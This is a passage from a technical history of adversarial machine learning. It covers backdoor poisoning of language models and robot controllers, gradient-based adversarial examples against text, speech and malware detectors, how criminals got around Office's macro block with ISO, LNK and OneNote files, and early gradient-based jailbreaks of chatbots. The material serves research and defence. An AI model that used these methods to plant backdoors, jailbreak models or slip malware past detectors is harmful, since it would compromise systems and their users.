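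At that rate an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 comments, which is feasible with automated posting. But 250 comments might not be enough, because the test comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The estimate also comes from simulated comments on stored pages, and live sites may block automated posters.

Graf and colleagues then tested whether such comments could make a model favour one brand over another. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the comments shifted the largest model's preferences by 19 percentage points, but the shift fell to less than 3 points after fine-tuning on clean data. Larger models kept less of the effect, whereas in the agent study larger models were easier to backdoor. One possible reason for the difference is that the brand preference had no trigger, so ordinary training text about the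 same brands could counteract it.

### Vision-language models and robots

The attack method from *BadNets* needed little change for vision-language models. The *BackdoorVLM* benchmark (2025) includes versions of it with a trigger in the image, the text or both, and poisons at most 5% of the fine-tuning data.

Robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements, were harder to poison. When *BadVLA* (2025) tried ordinary poisoning on one of these models, the robot either failed at everything or ignored the trigger. A redesigned attack trained the hidden behaviour and the normal behaviour as separate goals. It succeeded more than 95% of the time with a block of pixels as the trigger, and it also worked with a red mug.

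An attack on a robot must control it through many movements, whereas an attack on a classifier needs only one wrong output. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) identifies this as the main difficulty when little of the data is poisoned. Its attack poisons 1% of the data and optimizes the texture, size and position of a three-dimensional trigger object. *AttackVLA* (2025) combines an object with a phrase as the trigger and tests the attack on physical robots. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is the starting position of the robot's arm, so there is no suspicious object to see.

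Attacks on every modality after images have continued to pair a signal with a wrong response and to rely on data or models that nobody has checked. Researchers had to devise a new signal for each modality, and for robots they also had to change the training method.

Every attack described here was a researcher's experiment, so we can tell from these studies when the first papers appeared, but not whether criminals have used the technique. Such use would be hard to detect because a backdoored model passes ordinary tests. Criminals may also have little reason to try poisoning, since they cannot tell whether a developer will collect the web text they poison and may wait months for the finished model. A prompt injection, by contrast, can work as soon as an assistant reads the page.

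## Adversarial examples spread from images to text, speech and malware detectors, 2013–2020

Evasion attacks need no access to the training data. Spammers had been using them against filters for about ten years when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that small changes to an image can fool a classifier. Other researchers soon adapted the attack to text, speech and malware, and each time they faced a problem that images had not posed.

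### Photographs that become ostriches

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that would make a classifier give an image x a label l of their choice. Nobody can solve this exactly for a neural network, so they had a computer minimise

c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first part keeps the change small, and the second falls as the classifier moves towards the chosen label. The number c sets the balance between them, and the researchers tried different values.

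They succeeded with every image they tried on every network they studied. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a random selection of their altered photographs "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

Random changes to an image do far less damage than changes chosen to fool the classifier. When the researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still identified 51% correctly. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

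Some of the altered images also fooled other networks. The researchers split a set of digits in half and trained a network on each half. Images made to fool one network caused errors in the other 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When the changes were about two-thirds larger, the rates rose to 43% and 2.7%. Attacks therefore transferred between networks from the beginning, but only weakly when the changes were smallest. These rates count any wrong answer as a success, and causing a particular wrong answer is much harder.

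### Many tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results.

Suppose such a model looks at a grey picture of 10,000 pixels, each a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It answers "cat" if the total is above 0 and "dog" if it is below. Every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and a certain photograph scores +1, so the answer is "cat". An attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01, which nobody would notice. The attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights:

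(+0.02) × (−0.01) = −0.0002

(−0.02) × (+0.01) = −0.0002

Each pixel lowers the score by only 0.0002, but together the 10,000 pixels lower it by 2, to −1, and the model now classifies the photograph as a dog. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each pixel's change at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.02. In a picture of only 100 pixels, even the best choice of directions would have moved it by just 0.02. In general, the score can move by ε × m × n, where ε is the largest change allowed to a pixel, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. Because this total grows with n, an attacker can move the score further in a larger image without making the change to any pixel more visible.

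A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, but near a given image the gradient serves the same purpose. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack given by x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), where L is the loss. For a linear model, no other change within the limit ε raises the loss more. For a neural network the method is an approximation, but it takes only one gradient calculation, while Szegedy and colleagues needed a long search.

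One network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered with ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is large, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. For an ordinary photograph, changing pixels by the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record was enough to change the label.

The linear account also offered a reason why adversarial examples transfer between models. Two models that learn the same task should end up with similar weights, so an input change that causes an error in one should cause an error in the other. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one network's adversarial examples on a much simpler linear classifier. When both models misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

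Later measurements counted against part of this account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks that are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and change behaviour at the borders. If the account were right, an image and its altered version would lie in the same region, but they lay in different ones, and the path between them crossed more borders than a path in a random direction. Linearity is enough to make a model vulnerable, as the cat and dog example shows, but it can't fully explain why neural networks are vulnerable.

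### Text: nothing lies between two words

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) extended the attack to text in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*. They targeted a recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and keeps a memory of earlier words. To calculate gradients, the researchers first had to "unfold" the network, treating each reading step as a separate layer.

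The model represented each word by 128 numbers, and the gradient gave the direction to move each number to reverse the classification. An attacker could adjust an image's pixel values this way, but only 10,000 points in the 128-dimensional space were words, and the ideal point was almost never one of them. The researchers therefore swapped in the dictionary word that was closest to the right direction, and repeated this until the classification changed.

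The method worked on all 2,000 reviews, changing an average of about 9 words out of 71. But the network had trained on these reviews, and the swaps ignored grammar and meaning. In one negative review, the researchers replaced the opening "I" with "Excellent", which any reader would notice. If an attacker adds enough praise to a review, "positive" is also no longer obviously the wrong answer.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested models that answer questions about a paragraph. They added a visible sentence to the paragraph rather than making changes people wouldn't notice. The sentence resembled the question but concerned something else. If the question asked which city hosted one event, for example, the added sentence might name the city that hosted another. The models often took their answer from the added sentence, which was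 clearly an error because the sentence didn't change the correct answer.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, returned to small changes by editing single characters, since people easily read past a typing error. The model stores each character as a list with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet. The entry for the character that is present is 1, and all the others are 0. To replace a with b, an attacker changes the entry for a from 1 to 0 and the entry for b from 0 to 1. The gradient then gives an estimate of the effect:

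change in loss ≈ ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

If the gradient is 0.2 for the current letter and 0.9 for a possible replacement, the swap should raise the loss by about 0.7. This is called a first-order estimate because it assumes the loss keeps changing at its current rate from 0 to 1. The estimate may be inaccurate, but one gradient calculation produces an estimate for every possible swap at every position. Without the gradient, an attacker with a 200-character text and an alphabet of 70 symbols would have to run the model 13,800 times to test every one-letter swap. To find several edits that work well together, HotFlip keeps the ten most promising versions of the text at each stage and recalculates the gradient for each.

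Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a news classifier by changing up to 10% of the characters in a text. In one case, changing the last letter of "mood" made the classifier move a report about Soweto from "world" to "science and technology", with 95% confidence. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the news items, even counting only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. People classified 85.7% of the altered items correctly, compared with 87.5% of the originals.

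Replacing whole words was much harder. The researchers required each replacement to be close in meaning and the same part of speech. With one or two swaps, they could fool a film-review classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. Papernot and colleagues had reached 100% on a similar task without these rules. Papernot's team attacked a different model and allowed more changes, but much of the difference is probably due to the requirement to keep the meaning.

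### One string for every input

Image researchers had meanwhile found single patterns of pixel changes that could make a model misclassify almost any picture. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a text equivalent: a short string that would push a model towards a chosen answer whatever text it was attached to. They first put a filler such as "the the the" in front of each text in a batch. They then averaged the gradient over the batch, used HotFlip's estimate to choose better tokens, and repeated these steps.

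Adding one word to positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 46%. Three words cut it to 29.1%, and ten words to 13%. The attacker does all the computing beforehand, and anyone can then paste in the words. The added text is usually nonsense, though, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple checks can detect it.

Some triggers transferred very well to models that Wallace and colleagues had not used in building the attack. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where it does, adding a single word reduced one such model's accuracy from 91% to about 1% or less. The most effective words were those that appeared unusually often with a particular answer in the training data. The same word misled all the models because they had learned the same shortcut from the same dataset.

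Triggers transferred less consistently between question-answering models. A trigger for "who" questions worked 48% of the time on the model the researchers built it for, and between 4% and 22% of the time on three others. When they built the trigger using two versions of the model at once, its success rate fell to 34% on the original but rose to between 7% and 34% on the others.

They also built a trigger string that made the smallest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, produce racist text. The same string worked about as well on a version three times the size. In 2023, researchers used similar gradient-guided strings to jailbreak chatbots.

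### Speech: from noise to altered recordings

Sound, like brightness, can change by tiny amounts. This could make speech easier to attack than text, but a speech recogniser also processes its input much more than an image classifier does. It cuts the recording into short frames and converts each one into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a hand-designed summary of the frequencies that matter most to human hearing. A network then estimates which character the speaker was pronouncing in each frame, and a decoder assembles the characters into words.

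In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) exploited the step that converts sound into features. They computed the features of a spoken command, then rebuilt a sound from those features alone, with some noise added. The rebuilt sound kept what the recogniser used but lost much of what people listen for. They adjusted the settings so that people had trouble understanding the command but the recogniser still understood it. The attack required only the ability to play sounds to the recogniser, not access to its internals.

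They then played the commands through loudspeakers to two phones that used Google's speech recognition. The phones recognized 60% of the distorted commands and 85% of the normal ones.

| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, distorted | People, normal | People, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

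The attack failed to hide "Call 911", perhaps because Americans know the phrase so well. It also stopped working when the speaker was more than 3.5 metres from the phone. A stronger version required the code of an open-source recogniser and produced clips that sounded like white noise. According to Nextgov's *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* (2017), no listener could make out half the words in these clips.

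A burst of strange noise may still attract attention. The speech equivalent of an altered image that looks ordinary is a recording that sounds ordinary but that a machine transcribes as something else. By 2017 the best method, Houdini, could produce only transcriptions that sounded similar to the original phrase. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) removed that limit with an attack that could make DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser, transcribe any recording as any phrase.

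An image classifier gives one score for each label, so an attacker can raise the score of the label they want. The speech recogniser DeepSpeech instead gives a set of character probabilities for each frame, 50 times a second, and then merges repeated characters. The sequences "ccaat" and "caaat" both become "cat", and an enormous number of sequences can produce a longer phrase. Carlini and Wagner therefore minimised the loss that developers use to train these recognisers, which adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that produce the phrase. They calculated its gradient back through the network and the MFCC step to the individual sound samples. The rest of the method followed their image attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which minimises the size of the change and the loss together. Whenever the attack succeeded, they lowered the permitted volume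 of the change and continued until they could find no quieter solution.

They took 100 recordings and chose ten wrong phrases for each. Every time, the attack made DeepSpeech transcribe the chosen phrase without a single wrong letter. On average the added sound was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak was about one thirty-fifth as high. Hiding speech, so that DeepSpeech transcribed nothing, was easier and took a change 45 decibels quieter than the original. Making DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as a sentence was harder and took a change only 20 decibels quieter.

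The fast gradient sign method's single step could make DeepSpeech transcribe a recording incorrectly, but it could not make the system output a chosen phrase. When Carlini and Wagner tried this, the loss fell at first and then levelled off far from the goal. They attributed this to the MFCC step and the recurrent network, which make the output much less linear than an image classifier's. Their own attack took thousands of small steps and about an hour on one graphics processor for each recording.

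The altered recordings no longer worked after a loudspeaker had played them and a microphone had picked them up, and random noise too faint to affect normal speech removed the hidden phrase. The researchers could make versions that survived such noise or MP3 compression, but the added sound had to be 10 to 15 decibels louder. The attack also required full access to the recogniser, so it posed little danger to products whose makers kept their models secret, unless recordings made for one recogniser also fooled others.

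### Why the recordings rarely transferred

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, tested whether attacks transfer between copies of the speech recogniser DeepSpeech, in conditions that greatly favoured the attacker. They trained the copies on the same data with the same settings, then used Carlini and Wagner's method to make 17,243 recordings with hidden commands such as "open the door". None of the recordings worked on any other copy, and the command was not among the other copies' ten most likely transcriptions. This remained true when the copies started from the same random numbers, because small differences in how graphics processors calculate made the finished models differ. They then made about 240,000 more recordings with projected gradient descent, and none of those transferred either.

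Some changes to the audio did transfer when the target was much easier. When the target was the recogniser's second choice for what the speaker had said, 6.5% of the quieter changes and 40% of the louder ones transferred. For its third choice, the figures were 3% and 31%.

The comparison with images is not quite fair, because Szegedy and colleagues counted any wrong digit as a success, while a recording had to produce an exact phrase. If another recogniser had a 90% chance of transcribing each letter of a 20-letter hidden command as intended, independently of the rest, it would get the whole command only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

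In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause of this limited transfer by changing one part of a speech recogniser at a time. They built a very small recogniser for only the spoken numbers one to nine, trained five copies, and measured how often a number hidden in audio to attack one copy was also recognised by another.

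| Change to the small recogniser | Examples that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Trainable layers instead of MFCCs | 60% |
| Convolutional layer (as in image classifiers) instead of the recurrent one | 88% |
| One answer per recording instead of a character per frame | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer phrases | 4% |
| Pictures of digits instead of recordings | 19% |

The main obstacle to transfer was that the recogniser had to produce a sequence of characters. When it gave one answer per recording, as an image classifier does, almost every example transferred. The difficulty did not come from sound itself, since images transferred less well than recordings in the same system. These results support the arithmetic above, but they come from a toy system. When the researchers made the same kinds of changes to DeepSpeech, transfer stayed at zero, which they attributed to the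 model's size and complexity.

Others thought the attacks were partly to blame. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that the failed recordings fitted DeepSpeech too closely, as Wallace and colleagues' triggers had fitted one model. It reports that recordings made to withstand random noise did transfer from DeepSpeech to Microsoft's commercial speech service. So "almost never" is fair for the standard attacks, but not for every gradient-based attack.

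Many newer recognisers first learn from large amounts of speech without transcripts, a method known as self-supervised learning. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) found that hidden phrases transferred between these models, although earlier recognisers had mostly resisted such transfer. A defender who had relied on the 2020 result would have lost that protection by upgrading to a better recogniser. But in 2025, Jin, Su and colleagues wrote in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* that most audio examples still did not transfer, because attackers built them on a single model.

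Abdullah and colleagues noted in 2020 that attacks on the conversion step had been able to transfer between speech recognisers all along. Different recognisers convert sound in similar ways, so these attacks depend much less on the particular network behind that step.

### Malware: the file must still run

Malware detectors often reduce a program to a list of yes-or-no features, such as which permissions an Android app requests and which system functions it calls. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) used gradients to find the features that would do most to make a malicious app look harmless. Removing a feature could break the malware, so they only added features, and only those that an attacker can add by inserting lines in the app's manifest, the file that lists its components and permissions. This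 closely resembles the good-word attack on spam filters, in which the spammer keeps the sales pitch and adds innocent words.

Malware detection is only partly an example of attacks migrating from images. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) used gradients to disguise malicious PDF files in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a few months before Szegedy and colleagues published their image attack. Their method relied on adding content to the files. Work on images gave malware researchers methods for attacking deep networks, but they already had the idea of using gradients to evade a detector.

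A harder problem is that an attacker can use a gradient to find which features to change, but not to produce a program that has them. The attacker must still write an app that has exactly those features and does the same harm as before, and such an app may not exist. Image attacks avoid this problem because the altered pixel values already make up the finished image.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four requirements for a real attack of this kind. The attacker must have a practical way to make the change, and the malware must behave as it did before. The result must also look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive any cleaning the detector does first, such as deleting code that never runs.

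Their own attack took working pieces of code from harmless apps and transplanted them into malware. It placed each piece behind a condition that is never true, so the code would not run, and wrote the condition so that analysis software could not easily detect this. Transplanted code brings unwanted features along with the wanted one. If the wanted feature lowers the malware score by 0.5 and three others that come with it each raise it by 0.1, the score falls by only 0.2. The attack therefore chose pieces by their total effect on the score. The resulting apps evaded both a well-known research detector and a version of it hardened against evasion. Each app took only minutes to make.

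Similar limits apply outside malware. An altered sentence has to keep its meaning, and a hidden voice command has to work after being played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone. An attack that succeeds only on a model's internal numbers shows that the model is weak, but an attacker still has to turn those numbers into an input the model can receive.

### How long each adaptation took

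The first papers on text, malware and hidden voice commands appeared within about four months of each other in 2016, although the three problems are very different. One reason may be that few people were working on them. Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel worked on both the text and malware attacks, and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner worked on both speech attacks. The timing may therefore reflect what a few researchers chose to try next as much as how hard each kind of input was to attack.

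They also depend on what counts as the same attack. Carlini and Wagner cite a 2015 attack on music classifiers, which would put audio ahead of text if counted. The table below counts from December 2013 and leaves out both that attack and the earlier work on PDF files.

| Modality | First paper | Years since the image result | Obstacle | How researchers overcame it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Papernot and colleagues, April 2016 | 2.3 | No values exist between words, and readers notice edits | Took the nearest word in the gradient's direction; later edited single characters |
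| Malware | Grosse and colleagues, June 2016 | 2.5 | The file must still run | Added features without removing any; later transplanted working code |
| Speech, as noise | Carlini and colleagues, August 2016 | 2.6 | The recogniser converts sound into features first | Rebuilt the sound from those features |
| Speech, in altered recordings | Carlini and Wagner, January 2018 | 4.0 | The output is a whole phrase | Used a loss that covers every way to produce the phrase, and took many small steps |

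## Malware changes file types when Office macros are blocked, 2021–2023

Malware writers were disguising their code years before spammers began turning text into pictures. Early antivirus programs searched files for a signature, a sequence of bytes found in every copy of a known virus. Virus writers responded by encrypting each copy with a different key. Only the short decryption routine stayed the same, so scanners began to search for that instead. Polymorphic viruses then wrote a new decryption routine for every copy. *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) described how antivirus companies responded. Their scanners ran a suspect program inside a simulated computer, let the virus decrypt itself, and then searched the memory for the signature. This worked because the decrypted code was the same in every copy. The hard part was deciding how long to run each program, since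 a virus could start with useless instructions and the scanner might stop too early.

In the mid-1990s, viruses moved from programs into documents through macros, the small programs that Office documents can contain. Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) traces the history. The researcher Joel McNamara wrote the first document macro virus in 1994 and kept it secret. In 1995 an unknown author released another, called Concept, which reportedly caused half of all virus infections by late 1997. Macro malware faded after 2000, partly because thieves wanted to record keystrokes and intercept web traffic, which macros could not do. It returned in the early 2010s, when criminals realised that a macro only had to download and run an ordinary malicious program. By then most people had learned not to open programs that arrived by e-mail, but they still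 opened documents.

### How a disk image hides a file's origin

For years, Office asked users to click a button before it would run a macro, so criminals put a picture in the document telling the reader to click. From 2015, Check Point Research used optical character recognition to find these pictures. Criminals altered the lettering and defenders cleaned up the images, as they had in the image-spam years. Detection improved a lot, but this did not protect people with only a basic antivirus program.

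In 2022 Microsoft removed the button that let users run macros in Office files from the internet. Office recognises these files by the Mark of the Web, a hidden label that browsers and mail programs add when they save a download. Users can still run the macros, but they must first open the file's properties and tick a box marked "Unblock", according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*.

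The mark's weakness is that Windows stores it beside the file's contents, in a space that exists only on drives formatted with NTFS, the usual Windows file system. Han Shan's *Why so, ISO?* explains how this affects ISO files, which are copies of entire CDs or DVDs. An ISO file includes the disc's own file system, which has no space for the mark. When someone downloaded an ISO file and double-clicked it, Windows opened it like a disc in a drive. The ISO file had the mark, but the files inside did not, so Windows treated them as local files.

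Archives such as ZIP and RAR files could have the same effect, depending on the program that unpacked them. Outflank's *Mark-of-the-Web from a Red Team's Perspective* (2020) reports that 7-Zip added the mark if the user double-clicked a file inside the archive, but not if the user clicked the extract button.

An attacker could also avoid macros by using a Windows shortcut, or LNK file. A shortcut normally opens a program or document, but it can instead contain a command that downloads and runs malware. Switching file types did not require the gradient calculations that researchers had used against malware detectors.

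### What criminals did when Microsoft announced the block

Microsoft made the change in stages. In October 2021 it announced that it would disable Excel 4.0 macros, an old type that works only in Excel, and it did so in January 2022. On 7 February 2022 it announced the block on the main type, Visual Basic for Applications (VBA) macros. A preview version of Office got the block on 12 April. Microsoft withdrew it in early July after users complained, then resumed the release, which began to reach the standard version on 27 July. Companies on the slowest update schedule got the block in January 2023.

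In *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, the e-mail security company Proofpoint compared the malware campaigns it saw in October 2021 and June 2022. It found that the use of macros in attachments fell by about 66%, while the use of ISO files rose by more than 150% and the number of campaigns with LNK files rose by 1,675%.

The last figure sounds enormous because the starting number was tiny. Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* (2022) gives the approximate counts:

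| Campaigns using | October 2021 | June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| VBA macros | Just under 70 | Just over 21 |
| Container files (such as ISO and RAR) | About 70 | Close to 200 |
| LNK files | Fewer than 10 | Just over 70 |

A rise from 4 campaigns to 71 would be exactly 1,675%. Container files gained about twice as many campaigns as LNK files, but their percentage rise was less than an eighth as large. Many ISO files contained an LNK file, so adding the rows together would count some campaigns twice.

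The starting month matters less. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Proofpoint saw almost 700 VBA campaigns in 2021, or about 58 a month, so October was a little busier than average. If the starting point were the average month, VBA campaigns would have fallen by about 64% instead of 70%.

Counting campaigns also gives a campaign of a few hundred messages the same weight as one of millions, and one large group can change the trend. In March 2022, for example, Excel 4.0 macros briefly became common again, probably because the group behind Emotet, a large botnet that spreads malware by e-mail, was unusually active. But MS-ISAC's *Cyber Threat Actors Evading MOTW for Malware Delivery* reports a similar shift, with cases and samples involving container files increasing 173% between 2021 and 2022. MS-ISAC helps US state and local governments with security, so it sees different victims from Proofpoint's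 customers.

This is a weak natural experiment, because Microsoft's announcement reached every criminal at once and left no unaffected group for comparison. The timing is the best evidence that Microsoft caused the shift. More than half of the 15 groups that Proofpoint tracked using ISO files had started using them after January 2022, and at least ten groups had started using LNK files since February.

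The timing also shows that most criminals changed methods before VBA macros stopped working. Proofpoint's count ends in June, a month before the block reached the standard version of Office. Sherrod DeGrippo, then Proofpoint's head of threat research, told Computer Weekly that criminals began looking for ways around the block when Microsoft announced it. She saw no sign that the July withdrawal slowed them down. Microsoft had good reason to give notice, since many businesses rely on macros and needed time to prepare, but the notice also gave criminals time to adapt.

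### The route was known, but the timing and format were harder to predict

In *ISO files with Office maldocs protected view in Office 2019 and 2021*, Stevens (2022) recalls noticing about five years earlier that Word did not treat a document inside a downloaded ISO file as coming from the internet. In March 2020, Outflank, a security firm that tests companies by attacking them, described in detail how to exploit this and said that criminals were already doing so.

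Microsoft had fixed part of the problem before it announced the VBA block. From about August 2021, updated copies of Office 2019 and Office 2021 checked whether a document came from a marked ISO file and, if so, opened it in a restricted mode. Office 2016 did not, and Windows itself still ignored the mark for other files inside the ISO. This may be one reason LNK files became so popular, since an LNK file inside an ISO bypassed both the macro block and the Office fix.

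Proofpoint had expected criminals to move away from macros and first thought they might favour XLL files, which add functions to Excel, but these became only slightly more common. Security companies had similar trouble with PDF spam in 2007, when they all saw the new format but disagreed widely about how much of it there was.

Defenders could still have prepared without guessing which format attackers would choose. In 2020, Outflank had already advised organizations to block container files in email where they could. A detection engineer at the security company Red Canary, writing as Han Shan, later pointed out that people rarely have a good reason to email a disk image, and that most genuine ones are too large to send. Many organizations could therefore have blocked disk images before 2022 with little disruption. ZIP files were harder to block because people email them routinely.

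### From disk images to OneNote

On 8 November 2022, Microsoft updated Windows so that files inside an ISO file would receive the mark. It also fixed two related flaws in how Windows handled ZIP archives, SecurityWeek reported. Within two weeks, Vumetric's *New attacks use Windows security bypass zero-day to drop malware* (2022) described a campaign spreading Qbot, a common type of malware, using another flaw that stopped Windows from showing its warning even when a file had the mark.

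Other criminals tried OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. A OneNote page can contain other files, so they hid a malicious script behind a picture of a button and told the reader to double-click it. OneNote displayed a warning, but the script ran if the reader clicked through. Proofpoint counted 6 campaigns of this kind in December 2022 and more than 50 in January 2023. Several antivirus programs failed to detect the early files.

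Microsoft responded faster this time. In January it quietly changed how the mark applied to files attached to OneNote pages, according to SecurityWeek, though criminals could still persuade people to open them. It later changed OneNote's default settings too, according to Security MEA's *H1 2023 ESET Threat Report Highlights Remarkable Adaptability Of Cybercriminals*. Emotet's operators were late to adopt OneNote and were still sending Word documents with macros in March 2023. Cisco Talos' *Emotet switches to OneNote* attributes their switch to falling success rates.

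By then criminals were also using several other formats. In a method called HTML smuggling, the attachment is a web page containing encoded data, and the victim's browser assembles the malware from it. Computer Weekly's *MS macro-blocking has forced cyber criminals to innovate* (2023) reports that its use rose sharply from June to October 2022, fell back, and rose again from February 2023. Some groups sent PDF files with links to malware. In June, VirusTotal (2023), a service that checks suspicious files, recorded its highest peak in PDF use for two years.

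Macros had almost vanished from Proofpoint's data by May 2023, but no single format had replaced them. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes a pattern in which one or a few groups adopted a new method and others copied it over the following weeks or months. A defender who watches the leading groups may get some warning, but it could be short, since OneNote campaigns grew from 6 to more than 50 in a single month.

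Criminals kept using LNK files after many of these experiments had ended. In 2025, they were still exploiting a flaw in how Windows handles these files, until Microsoft fixed it that November, according to Petri's *Microsoft Patches Widely Exploited Windows LNK Zero-Day Vulnerability*.

### Do attackers simply move somewhere else?

People have long made the same objection to locks, cameras and police patrols, and criminologists have tested it. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. Most evaluations checked for more than one kind of displacement, such as crime moving to a nearby area, a different target or another time of day. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks, and diffusion of benefits, a drop in crime that the project had not directly targeted,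 appeared in 27%. In 13 studies that allowed a fuller comparison, the projects prevented more crime, on average, than they moved to other places.

The macro case most resembles what criminologists call tactical displacement, in which offenders keep the same goal but change their method. The review found tactical displacement in 22% of checks, but there were only 49 checks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* also warns that researchers may miss displacement to places they cannot measure.

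The same guide explains why malware senders differ from the average offender in these studies. Offenders are more likely to switch methods when they commit crimes for money, already have the skills for the new method, and have other opportunities close by. All of this was true of the people sending macros, who were running a business, already knew how to get people to open attachments, and had access to public instructions for using container files. A ransomware gang has much more reason to look for another way in than a casual shoplifter, who may give up when the local shop installs better security.

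One of Trend Micro's security products blocked 4.26 million malware files in e-mail in 2022, 29% more than in 2021, according to the company's *Email Threat Landscape Report*. Known malware fell by 32%, or about 240,000 files, which Trend Micro attributes to the macro block, but unknown malware rose by 46%, or about 1.2 million files. Ransomware files fell by 42%, but they had also fallen in the two previous years, so the macro block can explain at most part of that decline.

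Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* reports that the company blocked 144.7 million malicious attachments that year, 15% more than in 2024.

These are all counts of files that a product stopped, and they are a poor measure of harm. They rise when a company gains customers or improves its detection. They also rise when criminals alter their files more often, as happened with polymorphic viruses, because one piece of malware then turns up as many different files. To measure the effect of the block, researchers would need to know how many computers criminals infected and how many they would have infected if macros had still worked, and these counts include neither number.

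There is better evidence that the block made criminals' work harder. Check Point Research predicted this in February 2022, arguing that even if criminals found ways around the block, paying for them would drive out some of the poorest and least skilled. Its argument rested on one case, a Nigerian spammer who hated every expense, but the Emotet botnet later provided some support. Emotet's operators tried LNK and XLL files in 2022, then ran three different campaigns in early 2023. ESET (2023) found that they struggled to replace macros with anything as effective, that their attacks were shrinking, and that the botnet had been inactive since early April.

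Emotet is still hard to interpret. Police had disrupted it in January 2021, and it had been back for only a few months when Microsoft announced the macro block. ESET also thought a different group might have acquired it. ESET explained the silence by saying the operators had probably found an effective new method, which fits poorly with its account of their struggles.

More capable groups coped better. Selena Larson and Joe Wise of Proofpoint concluded from the speed of the changes that many groups had the time and skill to keep developing new methods. This took effort from the criminals, but it also made more work for defenders, who now had to recognise a new kind of attachment every few months.

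## Image and text attacks on chatbots, 2023–2025

Researchers had developed gradient attacks that made classifiers give wrong labels, and with chatbots they could use them to try to jailbreak the model. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, June 2023) tested this with both text and images. The text attacks mostly failed, and the image attacks always worked. Within weeks, a better text attack worked even on commercial chatbots. Images still looked like the bigger threat, but a year later researchers found that an image built to jailbreak one model rarely worked on another.

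### Why a failed attack proves little

Carlini and colleagues tested text attacks on three models: GPT-2, which had no chatbot training; LLaMA, which could chat but had no training to keep it harmless; and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA with that training added. The attacker could add 30 tokens to a user's message to try to make the model produce a toxic phrase. ARCA, the better of two existing methods, succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna.

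Those figures suggest that Vicuna's safety training worked, but they are only for tokens placed after the user's question. When the researchers placed the tokens before the question, the attack succeeded 2% of the time on LLaMA, which had no safety training, and 6% of the time on Vicuna. Safety training can't explain LLaMA's result, so the attack itself may have been weak.

The researchers tested the attacks on puzzles known to have a solution. GPT-2 almost always follows the word "Barack" with "Obama", but if the text before "Barack" is "The first name [", the model is likely to close the bracket instead. The researchers tried up to a million short openings in front of prompts like this and recorded the rare continuations. They then ran each attack to see whether it could find any opening that produced the rare continuation. ARCA solved 11% of the puzzles, and the other method, GBDA, solved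 3%. With ten times as many tokens, ARCA still solved only 31%.

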